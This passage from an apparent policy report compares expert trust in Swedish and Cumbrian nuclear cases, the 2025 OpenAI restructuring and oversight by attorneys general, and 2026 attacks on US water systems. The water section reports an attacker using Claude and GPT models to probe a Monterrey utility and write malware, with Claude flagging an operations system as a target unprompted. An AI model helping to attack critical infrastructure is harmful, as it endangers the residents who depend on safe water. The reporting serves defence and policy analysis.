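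This pattern fits the objection, but it could also be explained by familiarity. People who live near a nuclear plant for decades depend on it, but they also have neighbours who work there and can see how its managers behave after a fault. Storuman and Malå had neither the jobs nor the familiarity, so we can't tell from their votes which mattered more. The votes do show that Swedish communities could refuse and that SKB would then look elsewhere.

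Cumbria suggests that dependence alone does not produce trust. Sellafield dominated the local economy even more visibly, and many farmers were still suspicious of it. Dependence mainly made them keep quiet. The same could have happened in Östhammar, where someone whose brother worked at Forsmark might have hesitated to object at a public meeting. An opinion poll is a better test, because people can usually answer it privately. *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*, a British government news story, reports that 82 per cent of respondents in that year's annual poll in Östhammar supported the plan. So did 79 per cent of the 48 councillors who took part in the vote, which means the council's view seems to have been close to that of residents.

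The poll does not show why people said yes. Some may have trusted the safety case, while others may have wanted the jobs or thought that somebody had to take the waste. Economic interest probably explains much of Östhammar's willingness to consider the repository. It is a less convincing explanation for accepting a repository regardless of its safety, because the people who would gain the jobs would also live beside the waste.

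### When it is reasonable to rely on experts

Östhammar's councillors had better reasons to rely on experts than the Cumbrian farmers did, although they knew no more about copper than the farmers knew about caesium. The most important difference was the councillors' power to refuse. SKB needed the municipality's consent and so had to answer its questions. The British ministry needed nothing from the farmers and could ignore their warning about the fences without facing consequences for the mistake.

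Independent advice made the municipality's veto more useful. Without advisers, the council could have turned down a safe repository out of fear, or accepted a bad one because SKB's staff were friendly. The court, the radiation authority, the municipality's consultants and the funded critics did not all want the same outcome, so if one of them missed an error, another had a fair chance of noticing it. The Cumbrian farmers had only their own observations and what the ministry told them. The ecologists who say they warned the government could have helped, but the farmers had no money to hire them and no way of knowing they existed.

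The Swedish process also had more time. Nine years passed between SKB's application and the council's vote, long enough for a court to find a weakness and for SKB to respond. In Cumbria, officials had to act within weeks to keep contaminated meat out of shops. They were right not to wait for certainty, but they could have said how uncertain they were.

The two cases are harder to compare on how experts deal with error. British scientists made a forecast that proved wrong within a month, then damaged their credibility further by making another confident claim without admitting the mistake. SKB has not faced a similar test, because nobody will know for a very long time whether its canisters work. Swedish councillors could instead observe how the company and the authorities handled doubt before anything had gone wrong. The doubts were public, and SKB had to produce more evidence before the government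 would decide.

It can be reasonable to trust experts who later prove wrong. If the canisters failed, Östhammar's councillors would still have made sensible use of what they could know in 2020. Equally, the Cumbrian farmers had good reason to doubt much of what British officials said, even though the officials were right that some meat was too radioactive to sell.

An emergency leaves no time for nine years of study and usually rules out a veto, but the British government could have met some of the other conditions in 1986. Its scientists could have given a range of dates and said they had little evidence about peat. It could have paid an ecologist to advise the farmers, and asked the farmers to review the trial's design. It could also have protected the compensation of anyone who kept sheep on official advice, so that the government, rather than the farmers who believed its forecast, bore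 the loss when the forecast proved wrong.

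## California charities and the restructuring of OpenAI

Östhammar's councillors relied on a court and a safety authority to question the nuclear industry for them. In 2025 a coalition of California charities similarly wanted the state's attorney general to question OpenAI. The charities could not examine OpenAI's models, but they were mainly worried about its finances. OpenAI had started as a charity, and they wanted to know what it was doing with its charitable assets.

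### Who protects a charity's assets

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes the founding certificate, which dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and bars private people from profiting from it.

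California law treats a charity's property as held in trust for the public. A charity may pay salaries and own businesses, but it can't transfer its assets to investors for less than the assets are worth. Members of the public usually can't sue when a charity breaks these rules, so the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, acts for them.

California's attorney general can order people to testify under oath and hand over financial records and other papers. Families have to sue a chatbot company before they can demand documents, whereas an attorney general can demand a charity's records while still deciding whether to sue.

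OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general because it is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### How the charity came to own a business

By 2018 OpenAI's directors had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. The following year they created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, and moved OpenAI's staff and technology into it. The subsidiary could take money from investors but capped their returns at up to 100 times their investment. Any profit beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

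In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left. The charities' petition cites this as proof that investors and executives held the real power. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replies that nearly all employees had supported Altman, and that the board became larger and better run afterwards.

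In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign on OpenAI's structure, a separate nonprofit would do philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

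### What the charities asked for

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had started writing to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2024. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the group's president, Robert Weissman, argued that Altman's return showed that "for-profit interests defeated non-profit considerations". Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate and, if appropriate, to have the nonprofit dissolved and its assets put to charitable use. The Markup (2025) reported on 23 January 2025 that Bonta's office had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, as part of what the office called an ongoing investigation.

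Six days later, the leaders of 27 California foundations and community groups asked Bonta to take legal action. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025) sets out their precedents, which came from health insurance. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed care business into a for-profit subsidiary, and regulators pressed it until it agreed to fund two independent foundations with more than $3 billion in cash and stock. Another insurer, Health Net, funded a third foundation when it became for-profit. The letter to Bonta was signed by the heads of two of these foundations, who knew little about language models but whose own organisations existed because officials had enforced charity law against a large company.

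On 9 April the coalition, which became known as EyesOnOpenAI, filed its petition. More than 50 organisations, including unions, signed it. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. The coalition wanted him to halt the restructuring, work out the full value of the charitable assets, and have them transferred to charities independent of OpenAI.

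The petitioners built their case from tax returns, founding papers, court filings, OpenAI's blog posts and press reports, none of which required access to a model. But they acknowledged that they could not tell how large the nonprofit's stake was, or whether the nonprofit had agreed to fair terms in the deals that reduced that stake. They therefore asked Bonta for forensic accounting, a detailed reconstruction of where assets had gone.

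They also made a claim that went beyond their evidence. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* refers to "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets, but that was the reported value of the whole of OpenAI, in which Microsoft and other investors had large claims. The petition used a minimum of $97.4 billion, which Elon Musk and fellow investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February. Some signatories might also have benefited from the proposed remedy, which would have allowed the money to go to existing charities.

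The coalition asked for a meeting with Bonta and got one in May, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, then followed it with an urgent letter that summer. Although the charities could not make Bonta share what his office was learning, they could keep asking him about it.

### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would get ordinary shares with no cap on their returns.

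Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". They called the claim that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control "just not true". Their denial was accurate by 15 May, but the petition had described the plan as it stood in April. Delaware's justice department later confirmed that OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

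The lawyers had better answers on other points. They said that an independent valuation had supported the transfer of assets in 2019, and that the health insurance cases depended on a law about health facilities. They also wrote that the coalition's legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". This was true of some of the positions, but it did not make them wrong.

OpenAI had meanwhile set up a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. Its members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, one of the petitioners. The petition was about who should control the nonprofit's money, but the commission invited every petitioner to suggest how to spend it in areas such as health and education.

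### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. California's agreement does not state the size of the stake. Microsoft received roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

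Whether 26 per cent was fair depends largely on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors' caps under the old structure added up to $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit owned everything beyond that. If OpenAI eventually paid out exactly $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure but would get $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the old structure would have given the nonprofit $2 trillion and the new one would give it $780 billion. The two are equal when the total payout, *T*, in trillions of dollars, satisfies

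*T* − 1 = 0.26*T*, so *T* ≈ 1.35

This leaves out the warrant and a smaller capped stake that the nonprofit also held, but it shows why valuers could disagree. The charity exchanged a claim on extraordinary success for a share of any success, and nobody knows how likely extraordinary success is.

The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of stock, and its own board decides whether to give up that stock, according to California Department of Justice (2025). But when the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The eighth was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety and security committee. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid fragmented governance. The agreement required that, within a year, at least one more director serve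 only on the Foundation's board.

Kolter's committee belongs to the Foundation and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

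### The demands and the result

| What the petition sought | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An end to the plan to remove the nonprofit's control | The nonprofit kept control. | Met |
| A thorough investigation, with forensic accounting | Both attorneys general reviewed the plan, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. California's agreement includes no accounts. | Partly met |
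| A valuation of at least $97.4 billion, including the right to control OpenAI | The nonprofit got shares worth about $130 billion and kept control. California's agreement includes no valuation. | Partly met |
| A strong board independent of OpenAI's management and investors | Two Foundation directors must stay off the company's board, but Altman and the others may serve on both. | Partly met |
| A lawsuit to halt the restructuring | Bonta agreed not to object. | Refused |
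| Transfer of all charitable assets to independent charities | The OpenAI Foundation kept them. | Refused |

The coalition's clearest success was therefore on nonprofit control. In its petition, it criticized the loss of that control but proposed taking the money away from OpenAI and giving it to others. The Foundation will instead choose its own causes. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against risks from AI.

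Critics doubted that the nonprofit's control meant much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, though the quick reversal supports Weissman's conclusion. The October terms add written duties and a committee that can stop releases, but the directors still have to be willing to act on them when employees and investors object.

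### Who changed OpenAI's mind

In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition calls itself "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate and led OpenAI to abandon its plan. The first part is doubtful, because Bonta was already investigating before the coalition's letter of January 2025, and Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the planned conversion. Public Citizen has a better claim to have prompted an investigation, because it had been writing to Bonta since January 2024.

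The coalition's influence on the outcome is more plausible, since OpenAI credited civic leaders. But a company has reasons to thank community groups in public, and Jennings credited only her office and Bonta's in her announcement.

Former employees also sent their own letter about two weeks after the petition, Fortune reported. In a court filing that OpenAI later quoted, former employees called the nonprofit structure a "fundamental safeguard". This argument was closer to what OpenAI eventually agreed to than the coalition's demand to move the assets elsewhere.

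Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was suing to stop the change. Bonta's office declined to join him and said it did not see how his lawsuit served the public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's $97.4 billion bid, which OpenAI dismissed as a sham, may have had more effect than his legal arguments, because it made a low price for the nonprofit's assets harder to defend. Musk did not get the result he wanted either, and his lawyer criticized the October agreements as "hastily arranged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

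The attorneys general probably mattered most. OpenAI needed both of them not to object, and it told Bonta that its recent investments depended on restructuring soon. A long court fight with either state could have put that money at risk. The charities could add political pressure. Bonta is an elected official, and approving the original plan over the objections of unions and many of the state's best-known foundations would have hurt him politically.

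### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of the opposition. In 2025, as part of its defence against his lawsuit, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project, which both campaign on AI policy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they had coordinated with Musk. Both groups denied being funded by Musk and saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

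A company facing a lawsuit may legitimately ask whether its opponent is paying for a campaign against it. But a large developer can issue a subpoena at little expense, while a charity with a handful of staff that receives one has to find a lawyer, search its messages and perhaps reveal private conversations with other critics. That burden might deter even a group with nothing to hide from writing another public letter.

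### What the attorney general can see

Bonta's office had much of what reasonable trust required in Östhammar. It could obtain evidence that the charities could not, and OpenAI needed its cooperation. The agreement extends this access. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in who controls the company, in the company's mission or in the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a change.

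Even so, the attorney general's office depends on OpenAI for facts. Under the agreement, it relied "solely" on information that OpenAI had asserted to be true, though it promised not to object only if that information was accurate and complete. The attorney general protects a charity meant to benefit humanity, but is also an official of California, which had an economic interest in a deal. OpenAI employs thousands of people in the state and agreed to keep its headquarters there, and the agreement mentions the jobs and tax revenue this would bring.

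In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. It said text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It also asked him to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras as possible "self-dealing" by OpenAI's leaders, Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee.

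By July OpenAI had filed its first paperwork to sell shares to the public. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, coalition members Aguilar and Bracy (2026) describe the coalition's letter asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its unusual structure. They also say that Bonta's office confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in reply to a public records request, but they give no details of its subject. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) had described the October agreement as settling an investigation, so either that investigation never fully closed or the office opened another.

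Aguilar and Bracy also claim that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. This is hard to reconcile with the record, since Delaware hired Moelis to analyse the deal and OpenAI says the Foundation's board had independent financial advisers. But Jennings's announcement does not give Moelis's conclusion, and OpenAI's board chose its own advisers. Publishing the Moelis analysis, with commercial secrets removed, could settle much of the argument.

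The safety committee's work is even harder to judge from outside. If OpenAI delays a model, outsiders can't tell from the delay alone whether the committee ordered it or the company's managers had already decided to wait. Bonta's staff can ask at their quarterly meetings, but those meetings are private. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. If the report listed each time the committee had required a change, the charities could start to check whether the committee was using the power they helped to preserve.

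## Running services by hand: the 2026 attacks on US water systems

In late July 2026, attackers interfered with the controls of water systems in at least 12 states, and several towns kept their water flowing by running the equipment by hand. The California charities relied on an attorney general who had powers they lacked, but small American water systems rely on distant agencies mostly for warnings, and their operators have to restart a stopped pump themselves. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI, but the attacks tested the skills a town would need if frontier models made such attacks more common.

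### How a small water plant works

In a typical small town, a pump lifts groundwater from a well. The plant filters the water and adds chemicals such as chlorine, and another pump sends it up to a water tower. From there gravity pushes it to people's homes without any need for electricity or computers. Water standing 35 metres above a tap arrives at a pressure of about 3.4 bar:

1,000 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 35 m = 343,000 pascals ≈ 3.4 bar

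A sensor measures the water level in the tower. A small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller starts the pump when the level drops and stops it when the tower is full. In WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*, Saman Zonouz, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, compares these controllers to a home thermostat. They can respond to several measurements at once, including water pressure and chlorine levels. Operators usually see the readings on a screen and send commands from it. The signals may travel by radio or over the mobile phone network to distant towers and to lift stations, which pump sewage uphill.

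Remote control lets a technician turn a valve or adjust a chemical dose without driving to the site. The treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, runs with less than half the staff it would need offline, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026).

An attacker who reaches the controls can hide the readings from operators or stop the equipment. If the pumps stay off long enough, pressure in the pipes falls and untreated groundwater can seep in, so utilities often tell customers to boil their water after a loss of pressure. An attacker might also damage pipes or pumps, which are expensive and slow to replace. Poisoning a town remotely is probably harder. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that this is the view of operators including Chris Hughes, who runs the water system in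 Cavendish, Vermont, with one colleague.

To run a plant by hand, someone who knows it has to go there, switch the pump to manual, watch a gauge and stop the pump before the tower overflows. The gauge has to work without the network, and the valves have to turn even if nobody has touched them for years. Staff also need written instructions and practice, because someone who has only used the screen may not know which valve to open. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) advises utilities to practise manual operation and routinely test their backup systems.

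The number of staff limits how long this can continue. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a plant around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

Many small plants can run unattended for part of the day, so they need fewer staff. But Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700, has only two people in its public works department.

### Braham and three other Minnesota cities

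The first sign of the attacks in Minnesota came on Sunday 26 July. John Israel, the state's chief information security officer, said early detection let officials warn other towns with similar weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) reports that 14 lift stations went offline at about 12:30 on Monday morning in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 near Minneapolis.

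At 9:34 that morning, Braham announced that its water plant was offline for an unknown reason. Attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the treatment plant. Residents still had the water in the tower, and the city asked them to use less of it. Suppose 1,700 people use 300 litres each a day and the tower holds 250,000 litres. The tower would run dry in about 12 hours, or in about 24 if everyone halved their use.

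Crews in Braham took manual control of the pump, and the city reported the water plant back online just under two hours after its first message, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*.

MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) sets out the statements of all four cities that were publicly named:

| City | What failed | What staff did | Effect on residents |
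|---|---|---|---|
| Braham | The controls of the well and treatment plant, so both stopped | Took manual control of the pump | Used less water for a few hours |
| Plymouth | Communications with two water towers and several lift stations | Disconnected the system and visited the sites | None reported |
| South St. Paul | Some automated controls | Ran water and wastewater services by hand | None reported |
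| Maple Plain | Some automated controls | Followed contingency procedures and declared a local emergency | None reported |

There is little evidence that Braham was unprepared and the other utilities were ready. The FBI and EPA said the effects depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, and partly on what the affected equipment did. If a device only reports the water level in a tower, the pumps can keep running when it fails. Braham lost the controls that ran its well. Its staff also switched to manual operation, but only after the plant had stopped.

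Size explains some of the difference. Michael Thompson, Plymouth's public works director, had extra staff to monitor the system and people to send to each site. "We plan for these types of events," he said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). But Maple Plain is about as small as Braham and reported no interruption. The City of Maple Plain (2026) did postpone that evening's council meeting by a week so that officials could concentrate on the attack.

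Maple Plain's staff had also dealt with a recent failure. On 11 July, the town's water system lost pressure after a radio link between the tower and the treatment plant failed. The City of Maple Plain said that alarms meant to warn staff of a lost connection had been switched off. The experience may have prepared staff for the attack 16 days later, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Being able to run a water system by hand is useful whatever happens with AI, because a faulty radio can cut off a tower just as an attack can.

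Four cities are too few to show what made the difference. WNOV (2026) reported that more than 30 Minnesota systems were targeted and that the state classified the names of the rest as "nonpublic". WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* says that most affected utilities kept operating by hand, but outsiders cannot check this or compare how well the utilities were staffed without a list of them.

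### Sixteen hours of reading gauges

Operators in Minot, North Dakota, had to work by hand for longer. On 14 March 2026, a ransomware attack disabled the system that monitored and controlled the city's water treatment plant. Operators read gauges manually for 16 hours while they removed the compromised software, according to National Law Review (2026). The plant serves about 80,000 people, and the attack did not affect the supply or quality of their water.

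Minot then took more than two weeks to get a new server running. Even when a town's own staff can restore the water, the town may need outside specialists to restore its computers.

### Boil-water notices and the national count

Minnesota officials said drinking water had stayed safe. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) said on 30 July that the attacks had led to boil-water notices. Both statements can be true because they cover different places.

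The clearest case was in Clayton County, Georgia, near Atlanta. A pump station failed there at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, leaving some customers with low pressure or no water. Crews restored pressure by about 4 a.m. The county's water authority told customers to boil their water as a precaution, and withdrew the advice the next day after tests showed the water was safe. A week after the failure, it said that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption", but it has not established that an attack was responsible.

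Maple Plain also issued a boil-water notice in July, but it did so because the radio fault had caused a loss of pressure, not because of the cyberattack. The city warned that contaminants could have entered the pipes. Braham's request on 27 July was about how much water people used, not its quality. By Thursday 30 July no Minnesota community was still asking residents to change how they used water, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

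The national figures also need careful reading. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which kept operating safely. Two New Jersey utilities switched to manual operation to prevent disruption (Redmond, *Cyberattack targets 2 NJ municipal water systems*, 2026). In Coweta County, Georgia, intruders got into the system and tried to operate valves but failed, according to WSB-TV. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by 30 July. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-connected systems targeted in July, in at least 12 states (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026).

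A "targeted" system did not necessarily stop working. Minnesota's technology agency called a system "impacted" once investigators had confirmed malicious activity, even if nobody had lost water. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so 100 is less than 0.1 per cent of them. Still, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall so many targets suffering practical effects at once.

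US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). As of September, the government's attribution was still tentative.

### What is known about AI in these attacks

The FBI, EPA and CISA do not mention AI in their alerts about the July attacks. The attackers mostly chose poorly protected equipment that was connected directly to the internet. "You don't have to be a rocket scientist to do this," Zonouz said. The attackers did not need AI, though they might have used it without leaving any sign.

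The evidence is much better for an intrusion in Mexico. The security companies Dragos and Gambit Security investigated a campaign in 2025 and 2026 against several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for greater Monterrey. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes the findings. The unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore the utility's office computers and write malicious software. According to Dragos, Claude identified a system connected to the utility's operations as a potentially critical target without the attacker pointing it out.

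The attacker failed to get from the office network to the water controls, and Dragos found no evidence that the controls had been compromised. The models made it much faster to use methods that were already public, but they did not produce any new way to attack industrial equipment.

Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so it benefits when utilities worry about AI. But its report includes facts that make the incident less alarming, such as that the attack failed to reach the controls, and this makes the rest of the report more credible. The Monterrey intrusion shows that commercial models have helped someone attack a water utility, but not that they can shut one down.

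### Faster attacks on equipment that is slow to repair

Utilities worry about frontier models partly because the models are getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) cites a test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, on 898 known flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, or about 17 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, or about 13 per cent. Because the test used a collection of known flaws, the results do not measure the chance of breaking into a particular plant. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

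The speed at which attackers can exploit a new flaw matters because utilities repair their equipment slowly. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that a manufacturer has to certify any fix for a plant's controllers, and that installing it may mean taking the plant offline. Sometimes no fix exists. If an attacker can exploit a new flaw within a day instead of six months, a large bank may be able to repair its software that night, but a water plant that has to wait months for a certified repair will be exposed for nearly all of that time.

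Small organisations also have few people to do the work. In Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*, Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that supports local governments, said that the person in charge of computers is sometimes the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson.

State governments are better staffed, but many of their security officers are still worried. In a survey published in April 2026 by Deloitte and the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, 47 per cent of state chief information security officers said they lacked confidence in their ability to fend off attacks that use AI, and 63 per cent were not confident that their state could secure the data of government agencies and public universities. The survey measured confidence, not performance, and did not cover water plants. But small towns often turn to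 their state for help, so these doubts are a concern for them too.

### What the states asked developers for

Developers have given selected organisations early access to some models with strong cyber abilities, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic calls its programme Project Glasswing. In May 2026 senior security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join projects that test what new models can do.

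OpenAI briefed some state and local officials on its cyber models. Anthropic said it had briefed most states and the District of Columbia, and that several attendees already used Claude Security, a product it had just released to all customers as a test version. In May, Axios reported no similar step by Microsoft or Google.

The request in the letter was for states to take part in testing models while a developer could still change its release plans. Briefings and products don't give them that role, because officials in a briefing learn only what the company has decided to share, and a product helps only once it is on sale. The states had little leverage to insist, since they could buy or decline a product but issued no permit that the developers needed.

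Earlier access would also help a small utility less than it would help a state. Some local bodies are not rushing to get these models because they lack the staff to use them. A model might find 50 flaws in an afternoon, and a two-person public works department would then have to decide which ones mattered and contact the manufacturers while keeping the water running. Even Hugging Face, with its specialist staff, found that commercial models refused to help investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

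Cleaveland suggests giving early access to regional centres that serve many small organisations. Arizona, Texas and Oregon already have such centres, which provide free security support. This seems more realistic than training an expert in every town. One centre could also recognise the same weakness across dozens of utilities, which matters because the FBI and EPA found that contractors had set up some victims' networks in similar ways.

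### Volunteers, students and mechanical valves

Warnings alone have not worked well. On 7 April, more than three months before the July attacks, the EPA (2026) and other federal agencies published an advisory about Iranian-linked attacks on water systems. Zonouz and his colleagues found more than 7,000 controllers exposed to the internet, at sites including water plants, hospitals and airports. When they told the owners, 30 per cent took their controllers off the public internet. Some of the others may have protected their equipment in another way, but many probably lacked the time or knowledge to act.

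Several groups therefore offer practical help:

- Cybersecurity clinics at universities let students advise local organisations that cannot afford a consultant, much as law schools run legal clinics.
- Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio have civilian cyber corps. These are teams of volunteers who can help towns and schools, including during an emergency.
- DEF CON Franklin, which grew out of the DEF CON hacking conference, sends expert volunteers to rural water systems and works with the National Rural Water Association.
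- UnDisruptable27, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, helps communities add physical protection to their water systems.

Hughes in Vermont was one of the operators who worked with DEF CON Franklin. He told McLaughlin it was frightening to be "the only door" between Iranian hackers and his town's water. Talking to security specialists also alerted him to dangers he had not considered, such as an attacker bursting a pipe.

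Joshua Corman, who leads UnDisruptable27, recommends mechanical protection when a town cannot keep up with software. A valve that limits pressure changes can protect the pipes even if an attacker controls every computer in the plant, and a timer can protect a pump from harmful commands. Corman says such devices can cost less than cybersecurity. They work the same way whether an attacker uses a frontier model or a stolen password, so a town does not need to know what the latest model can do. But they do not restore lost readings or restart a pump, so staff still need to be able to run the plant by hand.

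UnDisruptable27 was still looking for communities to host pilot projects in February 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *UnDisruptable27 Newsletter* (2026), so it is too early to judge its results. Corman also runs exercises for people who would have to cope with a failure. At Dartmouth College that spring, hospital staff, emergency workers and others responded to an imaginary loss of water in the surrounding area, and rolls of a 20-sided die added unexpected events. Malcolm Schongalla, an emergency doctor who took part, was surprised at how quickly participants had to make important choices with little information. A hospital without water may have to postpone surgery and turn patients away, so a utility's plan for working by hand needs to include its most vulnerable customers.

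All of these groups have trouble reaching enough water systems. Cleaveland says volunteer programmes have deployed thousands of people, which is a lot for volunteer work but still few for 150,000 systems. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official who helped set up DEF CON Franklin, wants the federal government to pay for the work eventually. "We can't fund it with philanthropy forever," he told McLaughlin. But the Trump administration has cut staff and programmes at CISA, which John Boisvert, head of New Hampshire's Pennichuck Water, considers a crucial source of help for small operators.

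Braun and his partners are also working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents that would defend water controls in real time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding the project. The agents could help a town that has nobody on duty at night, but they would be another system its operators could not inspect. The plant would need a safe way to keep running if an agent made a mistake.

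### Were coached utilities three times as likely to finish?

The best-known figure in favour of human help is the Cyber Readiness Institute's finding, reported by Cleaveland, that water utilities working with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a cyber resilience programme as those working alone. Cleaveland chairs the consortium of university clinics, so she has an interest in showing that personal help works.

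Cleaveland doesn't give the completion rates with and without a coach, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A threefold increase could be a rise from 5 to 15 per cent or from 30 to 90 per cent, and a state deciding whether to pay for coaches would view these very differently.

She also does not say how the institute decided which utilities got a coach. If utilities volunteered for coaching, those with an enthusiastic manager or spare staff may have been more likely to ask for it. These utilities might have finished anyway. Suppose that well-staffed utilities finish 60 per cent of the time and overstretched ones finish 10 per cent of the time, and that a coach makes no difference to either. If 70 per cent of the coached group were well staffed but only 10 per cent of the uncoached group were, the completion rates would be:

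Coached: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

Uncoached: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

The coached utilities would be three times as likely to finish even though coaching had achieved nothing. If the institute instead sent its coaches to the utilities that were struggling most, the figure would understate the true benefit. Randomly choosing which utilities got a coach would make the groups comparable on average. Without that, a researcher would at least need to compare utilities of similar size, staffing and experience.

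Finishing a programme also doesn't show that a utility could survive an attack. A better test would be to switch off part of the automatic controls during a planned exercise and time how long staff take to restore service by hand. Coaching plausibly helps, since a coach can answer questions and chase up unfinished work, and most of the owners whom Zonouz's team warned did not disconnect their equipment. But the threefold figure is weak evidence of how much it helps.

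### Adaptation or influence

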